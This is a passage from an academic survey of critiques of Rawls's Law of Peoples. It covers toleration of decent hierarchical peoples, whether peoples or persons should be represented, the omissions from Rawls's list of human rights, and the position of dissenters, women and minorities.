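Some readers accept the less demanding terms because they fear what liberal governments would do with stricter ones. Tan answers that judging a society is separate from acting on the judgement, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. Intervention requires a judgement that the state is illegitimate, since no one may justly invade a legitimate one, but it also requires proper authorisation, a reasonable chance of success and a wrong grave enough to justify the damage, and it must be a last resort. Tan regards these as moral conditions, not just strategic ones, and expects that few wars to secure voting rights or free speech could meet them. Rawls himself separates judgement from action, since he does not think that every outlaw state is a proper target for attack.

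The distinction answers part of an argument by David Reidy, which Shang quotes. Reidy wrote that if equal standing required liberal rights, England and the United States in the late nineteenth century would have had no right against foreign states coercing them into giving women the vote. Tan could reply that both countries were unjust but that invading them would still have been wrong.

But Reidy also had diplomatic and economic pressure in mind, and Tan does allow some of that. He favours trade incentives and, in some conditions, disincentives, and he would let trading blocs make membership depend on liberal reforms, much as the European Union does. He also cites Pogge's suggestion that other countries need not recognise an authoritarian government's right to borrow money or sell natural resources in its country's name. For a government that relies on oil revenue, this could be as severe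 as many sanctions. A cosmopolitan can condemn a decent people's institutions without favouring force or sanctions, but Tan himself also supports some economic pressure.

His disagreement with Rawls is still narrower than the talk of toleration and intolerance suggests.

| Question about a decent people | Rawls | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fully just? | No | No |
| May liberal governments use force to reform it? | No | Hardly ever |
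| May they offer it incentives to reform? | No | Yes |
| Is it an equal member in good standing? | Yes | No, though it keeps its seat in bodies such as the United Nations |
| Should liberal foreign policy aim at a wholly liberal world? | No | Yes |

Rawls concedes that decent peoples are unjust and lets liberal peoples criticise that injustice. Tan therefore goes too far in saying that Rawls's toleration limits judgement as well as action and leaves liberal peoples with no principled basis for criticising decent ones. Rawls is less clear about what governments should not say. Tan quotes an unpublished 1995 lecture in which Rawls ruled out hostile criticism and propaganda by governments as a kind of organised political action. Affolter finds no such ban in Rawls's 1999 book and argues that a liberal government may protest officially if it does not call for sanctions. Both readings make sense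 if Rawls objected to campaigns but not to statements of disagreement.

Rawls and Tan disagree mainly about the purpose of foreign policy. Rawls gives decent peoples a place in ideal theory, which describes the just arrangements that we should achieve if we can. Tan would move them to non-ideal theory, so liberals would accommodate them for now while working towards a world of liberal states. Rawls also hopes for liberalisation but leaves it to decent peoples themselves. A foreign ministry could therefore treat Kazanistan's constitution as a problem to work on if it followed Tan, but not if it followed Rawls. The choice between the two views depends partly on whether that constitution oppresses the people who live under it.

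### By whose standard is a decent people oppressive?

Maffettone leaves Porter to address Tan's objection and takes up a related one from Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls held that only the oppressive use of state power can keep a whole society attached to one comprehensive doctrine. A decent people bases its laws on such a doctrine but includes minorities and dissenters. By Rawls's own account, then, its government would seem to be oppressive, which would make the idea of a decent people incoherent.

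Maffettone replies that every state restricts differences to some extent, so restriction alone cannot amount to oppression. To call a use of power oppressive, we need a conception of justice that tells us how a state should use its power. *Political Liberalism* uses a liberal conception, under which a government that enforces one doctrine oppresses its citizens because it must violate their liberal freedoms to do so. Critics who apply the same standard to Kazanistan assume that every society must guarantee liberal freedoms, which is the point in dispute.

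Maffettone adds that, for Rawls, lasting division over religion and morality results from people thinking and speaking freely under liberal institutions. People who grow up under decent institutions may therefore disagree less deeply. If so, their government would not have to suppress the kind of division Rawls describes. Maffettone does not claim that disagreement would vanish or that a government could simply eliminate it.

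The argument about standards shows that Rawls does not contradict himself, but it does not show that decent institutions are free of oppression. If each society were judged only by its own idea of justice, a sincere theocracy would never count as oppressive. Rawls avoids this result only because he also requires human rights and consultation, whatever a society's own idea of justice. He has to explain why outsiders should judge by only these requirements, and his critics have to explain why outsiders should add others.

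The argument about disagreement is weaker. Tan suspects that a society without visible dissent has stifled it, for example through religious or political indoctrination. A lack of deep disagreement is poor evidence that people are content if their government may censor what they read.

Maffettone's point about standards does affect Tan's argument in one place. Tan wrote in 2005 that decent peoples may find a demand for liberal rights an imposition, but that from the liberal point of view it is not an unreasonable one. Judging whether something is "unreasonable" requires a standard, just as judging whether it is "oppressive" does, and Tan uses the liberal standard. He would say that a liberal theory has to be consistent with its own commitments.

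Maffettone answers that liberals have more than one such commitment. They believe in liberal justice for citizens, and they also believe in giving others a justification they can accept. These commitments conflict in the case of decent peoples, and he does not claim to settle how to weigh them. Tan had described much the same conflict, between toleration and individual liberty, and decided it in favour of liberty. The argument about standards gives Tan no reason to change his answer.

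### Self-determination as a separate ground

Maffettone's other argument could provide the reason that Porter's principle lacks. Pogge and Beitz objected that liberal peoples, when choosing terms among themselves, would include many more liberal rights in the Law of Peoples. They suspected that Rawls kept the list of rights short so that decent peoples could accept it. Maffettone argues that liberal peoples would have reason to keep it short for their own sake.

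These peoples already secure liberal rights at home. In a theory that assumes they will keep doing so, an international guarantee adds no protection and reduces their control over their own affairs. Suppose all liberal peoples adopt the difference principle, Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst-off, and make it part of the Law of Peoples. If voters in one country later change their minds, they cannot withdraw on their own. Maffettone thinks the same problem arises even with guarantees of basic freedoms. A country that faces recurrent terrorism might restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists, and he thinks its own public, rather than the Society of Peoples, should make that decision.

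Affolter makes a similar case by imagining a world in 2200 where almost every country follows Rawls's own theory of justice. Spain protects liberal freedoms and a decent minimum wage but redistributes little wealth. If other countries must support the complaints of people whose government does not treat them as fully equal, Affolter asks, why would they not support poor Spaniards too? Liberals can answer that they would demand only what all liberal views have in common, such as equal civil and political rights. A short clause requiring only that would leave each people wide room to settle the details, so it would restrict self-determination much less than the difference principle would.

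Another problem with the claim that a guarantee would be redundant is that the same reasoning would exclude human rights from the Law of Peoples. Liberal peoples already secure human rights at home, yet Rawls has them include these rights. On Samuel Freeman's explanation, which Tan reports, liberal peoples want human rights everywhere to protect their own societies, because governments that violate them are a potential threat to world peace, and this motive does not extend to liberal rights. The explanation works only if the parties who choose the principles represent peoples rather than persons, and cosmopolitans deny that they do.

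Maffettone can still accept the cosmopolitan premise about individuals, since a group may have a right to govern itself simply because self-government is good for its members. He suggests that Rawls's domestic theory omits this interest in self-government because it treats society as closed, so citizens can take self-government for granted. He leaves open how much weight the interest deserves.

But his argument starts from the interests of liberal citizens, who share in governing through their votes. Other defenders of Rawls try to show that decent peoples govern themselves too. *Tolerating Decent Societies* interprets Rawls's criteria of decency as the institutions a society needs to make its own legitimate political decisions. In a passage Shang quotes, Reidy argues that the institutions of such a society belong to its members because the members shape them through their own moral and political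 judgement.

This is plausible for a Muslim in Kazanistan who accepts the official idea of justice. A non-Muslim has less reason to regard the outcome as her own, because she has no part in the final decision. Self-determination gives liberal governments a reason for restraint whether or not peoples resemble beliefs, and Tan can accept it as one value among others. But it supports recognising a people's institutions as worthy of equal respect only to the extent that members share in running them, and the dissenters who concern Tan have the smallest share.

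## Why should peoples rather than persons be represented?

Rawls gives each people one representative in choosing the Law of Peoples, a procedure he calls fair to peoples "and not to individual persons" (p. 17). A non-Muslim in Kazanistan therefore has no representative of her own in that choice, and she has no part in her country's final decisions either. Tan objected that peoples do not resemble the beliefs that liberals tolerate at home. Even if they did, critics could ask why a procedure for choosing principles of justice should leave out the persons who will live under those principles.

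### How individuals count

In Rawls's domestic original position, each party represents one citizen and tries to secure the best share of primary goods for them, meaning the rights, opportunities, income and other things that citizens need whatever their aims in life. The party does not know the citizen's religion, so it has to choose principles that both a member of a religious minority and a member of the majority could accept.

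In the international original position, each party protects the fundamental interests of a people. For a liberal people, these are its independence, security and territory, its civil liberties and the well-being of its citizens, as its own conception of justice defines them (pp. 29, 33–34). Representatives of its citizens have already chosen that conception at an earlier stage, where each citizen was represented as a free and equal person. Decent peoples have no such earlier stage. A decent people's representative protects the human rights and the good of its members, but in the light of the people's own common good idea of justice (p. 69). The representative therefore gives the interests of non-Muslims only the weight they have under that idea. If excluding non-Muslims from high office is compatible with their good under that idea, the representative has no reason to seek a rule against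 it.

The veil of ignorance, Rawls's name for the limits on what the parties know, gives them little protection, because the representative knows whether the people is liberal or decent. Rawls says the representatives of liberal peoples ignore any comprehensive view of the good because a liberal society, as such, has none (p. 34). This explanation cannot apply to a people with an official religion. Even a representative who did not know which religion was official would know that some religion was, and would have reason to protect its position.

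The legal scholar Mortimer Sellers, in a review also titled *The Law of Peoples* (2000), objected that undemocratic governments have no authority to consent to anything for their subjects. This partly misses Rawls's point, because his representative is a figure in a thought experiment and does not need to be elected. But Sellers also complained that Rawls has the same figure speak for both the people and the state. In a decent people these roles can conflict, since the state has religious priorities that some members do not share.

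### Do peoples matter in themselves?

In *Rawls's Law of peoples*, Beitz (2000) contrasts two kinds of liberalism. Cosmopolitan liberals judge international arrangements by what they do for individual persons. "Social" liberals, including Rawls, focus on societies and leave each one to look after its own members. For Beitz, the main theoretical difference is that Rawls tends to see a society as a moral agent in its own right, with collective interests and the ability to take responsibility for its conduct over time.

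On Beitz's reading, Rawls hopes to show that a theory with these more conservative premises leads to much the same policies as cosmopolitanism, which would leave cosmopolitans with little to criticise. Beitz suspects that the two views would still differ, especially over human rights and global distribution. Rawls therefore has to explain why peoples should matter in themselves, not only because they matter to their members.

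Rawls argues that a people should be responsible for its territory because land tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent looks after it and bears the loss from neglecting it. A people therefore may not make up for its neglect by conquest, or by moving into another people's land without consent (p. 8). But persons everywhere benefit when land is looked after, so they could agree to this arrangement for their own sake. The argument supports giving peoples certain powers, but it does not show that peoples alone should decide what those powers are.

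Rawls also thinks that a people has an interest in its self-respect. But a people has no feelings apart from those of its members, and it resents an insult only when many of them do. He could reply that respect between peoples is a relation between groups, which does not depend on how each group is organised internally (p. 122). That is true, but the relation may still matter because of what it does for the members, who may disagree about whether respect for their institutions benefits them.

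Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, finds it plausible that representatives of peoples should choose the principles for relations between states, but not that they should choose all the principles a moral theory of international law needs. This division is sensible, because peoples are natural parties to an agreement about treaties, borders and war. But the Law of Peoples also sets how badly a society may treat its own members while remaining in good standing. The members have interests in that question that their people's representative may not share.

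### Pogge's charge of inconsistency

Pogge (1994) was fairly conciliatory at first. Replying to Rawls's 1993 lecture in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, he agreed that a just world could include non-liberal societies, and that it was too early to tell how best to adapt the original position to international relations. But he doubted that the notion of a people was clear enough to carry so much moral weight, since borders often don't match languages, cultures or ethnic groups, and a group can be a people to a greater or lesser degree. He set these doubts aside to argue that even representatives of peoples should care about inequality.

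Pogge later made a more general criticism. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* (2004), he argued that Rawls changes the parties, the interests they protect and the kind of agreement they make, without justifying any of these changes. He returned to the problem in the chapter *Do Rawls's Two Theories of Justice Fit Together?* (2006).

Pogge uses "normative individualism" for the view that only the interests of individual human beings should count in settling moral questions. Rawls's domestic theory follows this view, so the interests of a church or a trade union matter only so far as individuals choose it and identify with it. In his international theory, however, peoples have interests that do not reduce to those of their members. Pogge says the interests of individuals do not count at all in the international theory. That goes too far, because the representatives of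 both liberal and decent peoples protect human rights. His objection is stronger if it concerns individuals' other interests, which have no weight of their own there.

The domestic and international agreements also differ in form. Domestic parties choose a public criterion of justice, which citizens use to design their institutions and revise them as circumstances change. For example, citizens decide whether individuals may own factories by asking which arrangement does most for the worst-off, once basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure. International parties instead choose rules of conduct directly. Pogge considers this the most important difference, since rules that suit one period may serve peoples badly in another. He allows that fixed rules may leave less room for error and corruption, but asks why this should matter more between societies than within them.

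The choice is also narrower internationally. Domestic parties compare Rawls's principles with rivals such as utilitarianism, while international parties choose only among interpretations of the eight principles (pp. 85–86) and therefore never consider whether every society should give its members equal political rights.

Rawls's most obvious defence is that decent peoples could not accept a procedure built on individualism. Pogge replies that they need not reject it. People who defend non-liberal societies today often stress how happy and secure individuals feel in them, and how disorienting and alienating they find liberal institutions. Their argument appeals to the interests of persons. Rawls also requires a decent people's idea of justice to take account of what it sees as the fundamental interests of everyone in the society (p. 67). The rulers of Kazanistan could therefore agree with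 liberals that only persons matter in the end, but disagree about what is good for them.

They could not agree if they reserved high office for Muslims purely because they believed God had commanded it, whatever the effect on anyone's life. Pogge points out that Rawls gives no evidence that any real society both rejects individualism and meets the criteria of decency. If Rawls wants to accommodate such societies only because they exist, he needs this evidence. If he would accommodate them even if none existed, he must explain why the rules should always make room for a kind of society that he considers unjust and hopes will become liberal. Rawls might answer, as Pogge recognizes, that respect reassures decent peoples only if it is unconditional. That explains why liberals should promise to respect decent peoples that exist, but not why they should design the rules around peoples that might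 never exist.

### A global original position

The obvious alternative is a single original position for everyone in the world, which Rawls associates with Brian Barry, David Richards, Beitz and Pogge (p. 82). Each party would act for one person, and the veil would hide that person's nationality along with religion, wealth and talents. The parties could even ask whether there should be separate states.

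Pogge finds support for the proposal in Rawls's own method. Rawls designed his domestic principles for a society that is more or less self-sufficient and closed to outsiders, though he admitted that this was a simplification. The whole world fits that description better than any country does. Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government would become either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil war (p. 36). Pogge answers that the global parties would choose a criterion for comparing possible world orders, so they would not have to choose a world government. If a world government endangered people's liberties, the criterion would favour another order, perhaps a federation. Accepting Kant's view of world government also doesn't commit anyone to representing peoples. Chen (2025), in *The peace theories of Rawls and Kant*, argues that Kant's theory of peace rests on a moral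 universalism that amounts to a global original position, and that Rawls departs from it by justifying his principles to collective entities.

The dispute has mostly been about wealth. Pogge proposed taxing the natural resources that countries extract and giving the proceeds to the world's poor, and Beitz wanted principles to limit inequality between countries. Rawls accepts only a duty to assist burdened societies, which ends once they can maintain liberal or decent institutions. He imagines two equally wealthy peoples, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a pastoral life and ends up half as rich. He thinks taxing the richer people to benefit the poorer one would be unacceptable (p. 117). Tan (2001) replies in *Critical Notice* that Rawls treats the existing distribution of wealth and resources as an acceptable starting point instead of asking whether it is just. Pogge adds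 that a people's choice may disadvantage persons who had no part in it, such as later generations or those at the bottom of a decent hierarchy.

### An example with ten people

An invented example can show how much depends on whom the parties represent. A people has ten members, eight of the established faith and two of other faiths. The table shows how well each member's life goes if the people reserves its public offices for the established faith, and if it opens them to everyone. Even the lowest number meets the human rights minimum.

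| Arrangement | Each of the 8 | Each of the 2 | Average | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved offices | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 4 |
| Open offices | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the parties to an original position are considering a rule that would require every society to open its offices. This people's common good idea of justice gives priority to government by members of the established faith, so its representative opposes the rule, and the people keeps its reservation of offices. The representative does not consider the averages, and would still oppose the rule if four of the ten belonged to other faiths, provided that the people still met the criteria of decency.

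Now suppose the party acts for one of the ten without knowing which. A cautious party uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 4 with reserved offices and 8 under the rule, so this party supports the rule. Another party treats all ten places as equally likely and wants the highest average. Reserved offices give an average of (8 × 10 + 2 × 4) ÷ 10, or 8.8, compared with 8 under the rule, so this party opposes the rule, as the people's representative does.

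Replacing peoples with persons is therefore not enough to protect the minority. If the parties go by the average, the minority's protection depends on its size, because the majority's gains more easily outweigh the losses of a smaller minority. If there were four members of other faiths, with the same values for each person, the average under reserved offices would drop to 7.6, and the party would support the rule after all.

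Pogge asked in 2001 whether Rawls's international parties use maximin, and the answer matters for cases such as a religious test for office. In *A Theory of Justice*, the domestic parties are cautious because they cannot estimate their chances of ending up in any given position and would not gamble with their basic liberties. Rawls also refused to trade those liberties for economic gains, so his domestic parties would reject a religious test however much the majority gained from it. A global original position would also lead to open offices if its parties reasoned this way, but a cosmopolitan would have to defend that reasoning as well as the choice of parties. Anyone who wants to choose principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance would have to defend both too.

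With different numbers, the cautious party would side with the people's representative. If open offices led to religious conflict and left everyone with 3, that party would prefer the reservation, because 4 is better than 3. A decent people could defend its hierarchy to someone who believes that only persons matter, as Pogge suggested. But it would have to show that the two members of other faiths are better off with the reservation than without it, not just that the people as a whole values it.

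Pogge also suggests a compromise, in which the international parties would protect the most important interests of persons as well as those of peoples. This is more promising as a way to address poverty than hierarchy. Liberal and decent peoples both recognise an interest in escaping poverty, so the parties could give it weight without offending either. But Kazanistan does not recognise an interest in equal access to office. If the parties protected that interest too, decent peoples would object to this as they do to a global original position.

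### Churches and universities

Rawls anticipates the complaint that it is inconsistent to treat peoples as equals when they do not treat their own members as equals (pp. 69–70). The critic assumes that equality has moral force only between individuals. Rawls replies that it can also hold between groups, if equality is appropriate to the matter at hand. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on some questions of policy, although only the Catholic Church is organised hierarchically. Others can likewise treat two universities as equals in certain circumstances, though one chooses its president through a consultation hierarchy and the other through an election in which even undergraduates vote.

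A group can reasonably ask other groups to treat it as an equal even if its own members are not equals, which answers the charge of inconsistency. For example, a government need not check how a church is governed before listening to its bishops.

But the comparison supports only a limited kind of equality. The churches are equals when the government consults them on policy, but they are not parties to the original position that determines their members' rights as citizens. If they were, and no one else represented the members, a Catholic woman might reasonably ask who had spoken for her. Rawls can reply that the Law of Peoples concerns how peoples treat each other, which he distinguishes from how they treat their own members (p. 83). Most of his eight principles fit this description, but the one requiring peoples to honour human rights does not. When the parties agree on what that principle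 covers, they decide how much protection each individual will have against her own government.

### Why begin with societies?

Freeman (2006), in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, defends Rawls's decision to base political justice on social cooperation. He develops this defense in his book *Rawls*, where he argues that cosmopolitans mistake the question Rawls is asking. The international parties must decide how separate peoples should treat each other. Rawls has already addressed some of what individuals owe to people everywhere, because the domestic parties agree to natural duties of justice, mutual respect and mutual aid that extend beyond the border. Freeman adds that Rawls never abandoned his view that every society has a duty to make itself just, so Kazanistan may still have a duty to open its offices even if the Law of Peoples does not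 require it.

Freeman also explains why Rawls starts with the members of one society. They must cooperate on terms the state enforces, so those terms must be ones everyone can reasonably accept. Relations between societies normally rest on treaties and go no further than the treaties say. People also need a society to acquire language, reasoning and a sense of justice, whereas a society can survive without much foreign trade. Freeman compares membership in a society to belonging to a family, where it matters whether a child is the parents' own, but her talents should not affect how much care they give her.

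This is a good reason to think that people owe more to fellow members than to foreigners, and it makes a global original position a less natural extension of Rawls's theory than cosmopolitans suppose. But it does not justify leaving members of decent peoples without representatives of their own. They too live under terms that a state enforces, so by Freeman's argument someone should ask whether they could reasonably accept those terms. The domestic original position tests this for citizens of a liberal people, but nothing in the international procedure tests it for members of decent peoples.

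Freeman describes the representatives of peoples as trustees or legal guardians, who must consider only the interests of the persons or society they serve. A trustee who manages a family fund that favours the eldest son does nothing wrong by following its terms, but the younger children would still want someone to ask whether the terms were fair.

In *Why Rawls is not a Cosmopolitan Egalitarian*, Leif Wenar (2006) argues that Rawls is less concerned with the luck of being born in one country or another than with the legitimacy of global coercion, that is, with when it is acceptable to use power over people who disagree. This concern brings *The Law of Peoples* closer to *Political Liberalism* than to *A Theory of Justice*, and Wenar thinks it rules out cosmopolitanism.

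Rawls's text suggests how the argument could go. Within a democracy, he builds his conception of justice from ideas in the public political culture, so that citizens with different religions can all accept that conception (pp. 31–32). Between societies, he starts from the idea that peoples see themselves as free and equal (pp. 33–34). Decent peoples share this idea, but not the idea that all persons are free and equal citizens. If other governments enforced principles based on that second idea, they would coerce decent peoples on grounds these peoples do not accept.

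The argument is persuasive when outsiders might use force or sanctions. But it concerns coercion from outside, and the coercion a non-Muslim in Kazanistan experiences comes from her own government, on religious grounds she may not accept either. Cosmopolitans can also choose principles on behalf of persons and use them to judge societies without enforcing them. It is also not obvious that international political culture contains only ideas about peoples, since Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Rawls sets aside as a liberal aspiration, is about persons.

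Wenar himself, like Buchanan, accepts representatives of peoples for only part of the subject and looks for something else for the rest. In *Contractualism and global economic justice*, Wenar (2001) finds advantages in Rawls's approach but argues that it cannot produce principles for the whole global economy. He proposes adding a cosmopolitan original position for economic questions.

### The Rousseauian reading

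Pogge's charge of inconsistency depends partly on how he reads *A Theory of Justice*. Nili, in *A Poggean passport for fairness?* (2010), argues that Pogge takes the book to be mainly about economic bargaining, so that its principles apply wherever people compete for scarce resources under shared institutions, including globally. Nili draws on Rousseau to read Rawls as mainly concerned with how citizens' political institutions shape them and recognise them as equals. Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, and in a just society it rests on "the publicly affirmed distribution of fundamental rights and liberties", not on income.

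Only a political community with its own sovereign institutions can affirm its members' standing in this way. If Rawls's principles of justice derive from the relation between citizens and such institutions, he has a reason not to apply them globally, since the world has no sovereign institutions of its own. Nili can then explain the other differences too, by arguing that persons do not need separate representatives at the international level because their own societies already recognise them, and that peoples need only rules of conduct because each has its own public idea of justice.

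Nili claims only that this reading is possible, not that everyone should adopt it. He believes that *The Law of Peoples* fails instead because it is too far from the actual world to guide foreign policy. His claim is convincing for a world of liberal peoples, where each person has equal standing in some society, so Rawls can represent societies without abandoning his concern for individuals.

Decent peoples are harder to fit in. Nili argues that consultation gives their members a meaningful voice, and so preserves a crucial part of the public support for their self-respect, though not in a fully just and democratic way. That may be true of the eight members of the established faith in the example. The other two can also speak and receive an answer, but the law publicly classes them as unfit for high office because of their religion. Pogge can treat this as one disadvantage among others, to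 weigh against whatever security or prosperity the society offers them. A Rousseauian has to take it more seriously, because on that view a society's institutions must above all recognise each member's equal status, and here they publicly deny it.

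## Are the members of a decent people protected well enough?

On the Rousseauian view, a law that bars non-Muslims from high office denies them equal status. Rawls can answer that they keep a great deal: human rights, their religion, a government that must reply to them, and permission to leave. A Muslim man who agrees with the rulers of Kazanistan will seldom need these protections. They matter more to a non-Muslim who wants to be a judge, a wife who has fewer rights than her husband, or someone who thinks the state should have no religion.

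### What the list of rights leaves out

Rawls compares his list of human rights with the Universal Declaration in a single footnote (p. 80). He classifies some of the articles and does not mention others.

| Article | What it guarantees | Rawls's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal dignity and rights from birth | A liberal aspiration |
| 2 | The declared rights without distinction of sex, religion or opinion | Not mentioned |
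| 3–18 | Among others, life, fair trial, movement, marriage, property and conscience | Human rights proper, subject to interpretation |
| 19 | Freedom of opinion and expression | Not mentioned |
| 20 | Peaceful assembly and association | Not mentioned |
| 21 | Taking part in government, equal access to public service, and elections by equal suffrage | Not mentioned |
| 22, 23 | Social security; equal pay for equal work | Rights that presuppose particular institutions |

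Benhabib (2011), in *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?*, finds Rawls's silence about Article 21 the most significant, because it means that he recognises no basic right to self-government. The would-be judge loses most from this omission. Formal equality, which is on Rawls's list, does not protect her from a rule that excludes every non-Muslim from the higher courts, because it only requires the law to treat similar cases similarly, and the rule treats all non-Muslims alike. It does protect her if an official applies the rule to her more harshly than to others.

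Rawls does accept Articles 16 and 18, but subject to questions of interpretation that he does not list, so it is hard to know what they require. Article 16 gives men and women equal rights in marriage and divorce, and Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion. Read literally, they would give a wife or a convert much of what a liberal state gives them. Benhabib observes that Article 18 is far more egalitarian than the unequal liberty of conscience that Rawls allows. A convert should at least be safe from punishment, because a decent people may not persecute any religion. It is unclear whether a decent people may give husbands more rights than wives.

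Rawls's list of human rights is fairly demanding compared with other standards. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, compares it with the peremptory norms of international law, which states may not change by agreement. Lawyers usually include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture among these norms. Rawls goes further by requiring liberty of conscience and personal property. He also agrees with the philosopher Henry Shue that the right to subsistence includes minimum economic security, since people need some means to make sensible use of any liberty (p. 65). Poor members of a decent people therefore have a claim to basic economic security, which many declarations of civil liberties leave out.

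Kazanistan treats its minorities better than the list requires. Rawls imagines that they suffer no arbitrary discrimination and that Muslims do not treat them as inferior in public or social life (p. 76), but he does not make these conditions of decency. A people with a much colder attitude to its minorities could still meet his criteria, so finding Kazanistan acceptable does not commit readers to accepting every society that would qualify.

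### Why Rawls keeps the list short

Rawls gives human rights three roles (p. 80). A society must fulfil them to be decent, fulfilling them is enough to rule out forceful intervention by others, and they limit how far peoples may differ from one another. If their main purpose is to limit sovereignty in this way, that is a strong reason to keep the list short, because any right added might become a reason for sanctions or war.

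Beitz objects that this purpose is too narrow. Governments and international organisations also use human rights to criticise, direct aid and support reformers, and a right can serve these purposes even if no one would use force to secure it. Katzer makes a similar point about existing international law, which generally lets other states enforce human rights by coercion only against the gravest violations. Equal access to office could then be a human right without exposing Kazanistan to invasion.

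Katzer also doubts that Rawls defines human rights by intervention. Rawls says that a society that fulfils them is safe from intervention, but it doesn't follow that every violation would justify intervention. The list also seems too long to be a list of grounds for intervention, since Rawls would hardly want foreign troops to secure the practice of one particular religion. This reading is convincing and partly answers Beitz, but it deprives Rawls of the simplest argument for a short list.

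Rawls's other arguments for a short list of human rights are weaker than they seem. He says that the rights on his list are not "politically parochial" (p. 65), which suggests that a longer list would be. Katzer replies that liberals are parochial if they assume without reflection that their own tradition suits everyone, but not if they reach that view after weighing everyone's interests. Rawls also describes human rights as necessary conditions of social cooperation (p. 68), and Freeman develops this idea in his defence. Katzer notes that it explains why the list should include certain rights but not why it should exclude others.

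Katzer thinks Rawls's best argument rests on self-determination. People value taking part in their own political culture, and liberals should weigh this against their wish to see liberal institutions everywhere, as long as the society protects its members' good. But people usually understand self-determination as freedom from outside coercion, while Rawls needs it to rule out even an offer of incentives. Katzer doubts that it can.

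This argument is about how foreign governments should behave towards the would-be judge's country. It does not show that her exclusion is fair, and Rawls never says it is. A short list of rights would still deprive her of an argument. Today she can tell her government that it is violating an international standard. If the Law of Peoples set the standard, her government could truthfully reply that it was in good standing.

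### Unequal liberty of conscience

Rawls calls doctrines that allow some liberty of conscience, but not equal liberty, "not fully unreasonable" (p. 74). A reasonable doctrine requires full and equal liberty, a fully unreasonable one denies it entirely, and many traditional doctrines lie in between. Christians and Jews in Kazanistan still have substantial liberties. They can worship, raise children in their faith and take part in a community that the state encourages to have "a flourishing cultural life" (p. 76).

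An atheist's position is less certain. Rawls says that the doctrine of Kazanistan's rulers resembles one once found in Islam, which affirms the worth of all decent religions and holds that belief in natural religion is inborn in everyone (p. 76). Rulers with this belief can respect a Christian as someone who worships God differently, but they may see an atheist as someone who denies what everyone knows. The human rights minimum covers freedom of thought as well as religion, so they are not allowed to punish an atheist for unbelief. Yet the government consults its members through groups, and Rawls does not say whether unbelievers would have one.

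### The position of women

Rawls takes the oppression of women seriously. He requires that consultation stop all violations of their human rights, and he sensibly suggests that women who have suffered such violations might hold most of the seats in the body representing women (p. 75). This would make it harder for a government to appoint a few compliant spokesmen and then claim to have consulted women.

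Rawls proposes the safeguard as a remedy for violations of human rights, but many disadvantages that women might suffer in a decent people do not violate any right on his list. A law that kept all women out of high office would raise the same question as the religious test in Kazanistan. Moreover, the body representing women only advises the rulers. Even if every woman on it opposed a law, the rulers would have to explain themselves but could keep the law.

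Consultation may also fail to represent a woman from a religious minority. The leaders of her religious community may defend family customs that she wants to change, while most members of the body that represents women may belong to the established faith and have other priorities. Rawls's guidelines for consultation contain no rule for people whose interests differ from those of every group they belong to.

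Rawls seems to expect more for women than his criteria guarantee. In his introduction, he says the inequality and subjection of women are one cause of the population pressure that leads to emigration. He says these problems can be resolved once women have equal political participation with men and an assured education (p. 9), and he suggests that such causes of emigration would disappear in a Society of liberal and decent Peoples. But a people can be decent without giving women equal political participation, and education is not among the rights he lists. Women in Kazanistan gained important reforms because the judges agreed with them, but judges in a country with a different common good idea of justice might sincerely disagree.

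### A right to leave without a place to go

Rawls knows that the right to emigrate may seem pointless if no country has to admit the emigrant. He answers in a footnote that many rights depend on someone else's agreement (p. 74), such as the rights to marry, to invite guests or to make a promise. The right to marry is not empty just because no particular person has to say yes.

He is right about the concept, but the comparison with the right to marry overlooks the purpose of the right to emigrate. Rawls calls emigration essential to a decent people "in view of the possible inequality of religious freedom, if for no other reason" (p. 74), so the right partly makes up for something that the society withholds. The right to marry doesn't make up for anything, so someone who never finds a spouse hasn't lost compensation that the state owed. But someone who can't find a country to go to is left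 with the inequality and gets nothing in return.

Rawls sees part of the problem. He says that the right to emigrate should not be merely formal for religious minorities, and that a people should assist emigrants when feasible. The country of origin might pay for their travel, but only other peoples can grant them visas, and Tan points out that a person who merely lacks equal rights would not count as a refugee.

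Liberal peoples could close this gap. If they recognise a decent people partly because its members are free to leave, they could commit to admitting those who leave because of its unequal laws. Rawls does not consider such a duty, perhaps because he thinks that the main causes of emigration would disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples (pp. 8–9). The causes he lists are persecution, political oppression, starvation and population pressure. He does not list the wish for equal citizenship, which would persist for as long as decent hierarchies did.

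### What dissent can achieve

Critics and defenders disagree most about dissent. In *Rawlsian Toleration among Peoples and Its Critics*, Wu quotes Tan's complaint that toleration "lets down dissenting individual members" of decent peoples. Wu replies that these members keep their basic human rights and have an institutional way to express their opinions, and that no one forbids them to speak or persecutes them for speaking.

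This describes the society Rawls has in mind, but his list of rights doesn't secure it. Shang points out that the case for respecting decent peoples relies heavily on dissent, but the list omits the rights to free expression, assembly and association that dissenters need. A decent people must hear objections within the consultation procedure, but Rawls does not say that its members may publish a newspaper, hold a march or found a party. The right to free expression in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration covers information and ideas "through any media", which would include what a minority user asks an AI system.

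Shang describes how a government could exploit this gap. It prosecutes a few outspoken critics on charges of threatening national security, breaking protest rules or evading tax. It also censors political news and relies on secret police. After a handful of trials, most people keep quiet, and the remaining dissent is mild enough for the government to answer politely. It is hard to show that any single case violates a right on Rawls's list, and outsiders may take the silence for consent.

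Rawls would not call such a government decent, because he requires officials to answer dissent in good faith. Shang argues that Rawls's criteria make it too hard to tell such a government from a decent one. He therefore proposes making protection of the right to dissent an explicit condition of decency. States that respect the human rights on Rawls's list but systematically repress dissent would fall into a separate category, "delinquent states", which other governments could openly condemn. This is a good amendment, and Rawls could accept it with little change to his theory, since most of his reasons for respecting decent peoples already assume that dissenters can speak.

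Where a government protects dissent, members can use it to change their society. Shang infers from Rawls's rules on dissent that a decent people could gradually extend its members' rights until it became a liberal democracy, or its members could collectively choose to keep their institutions.

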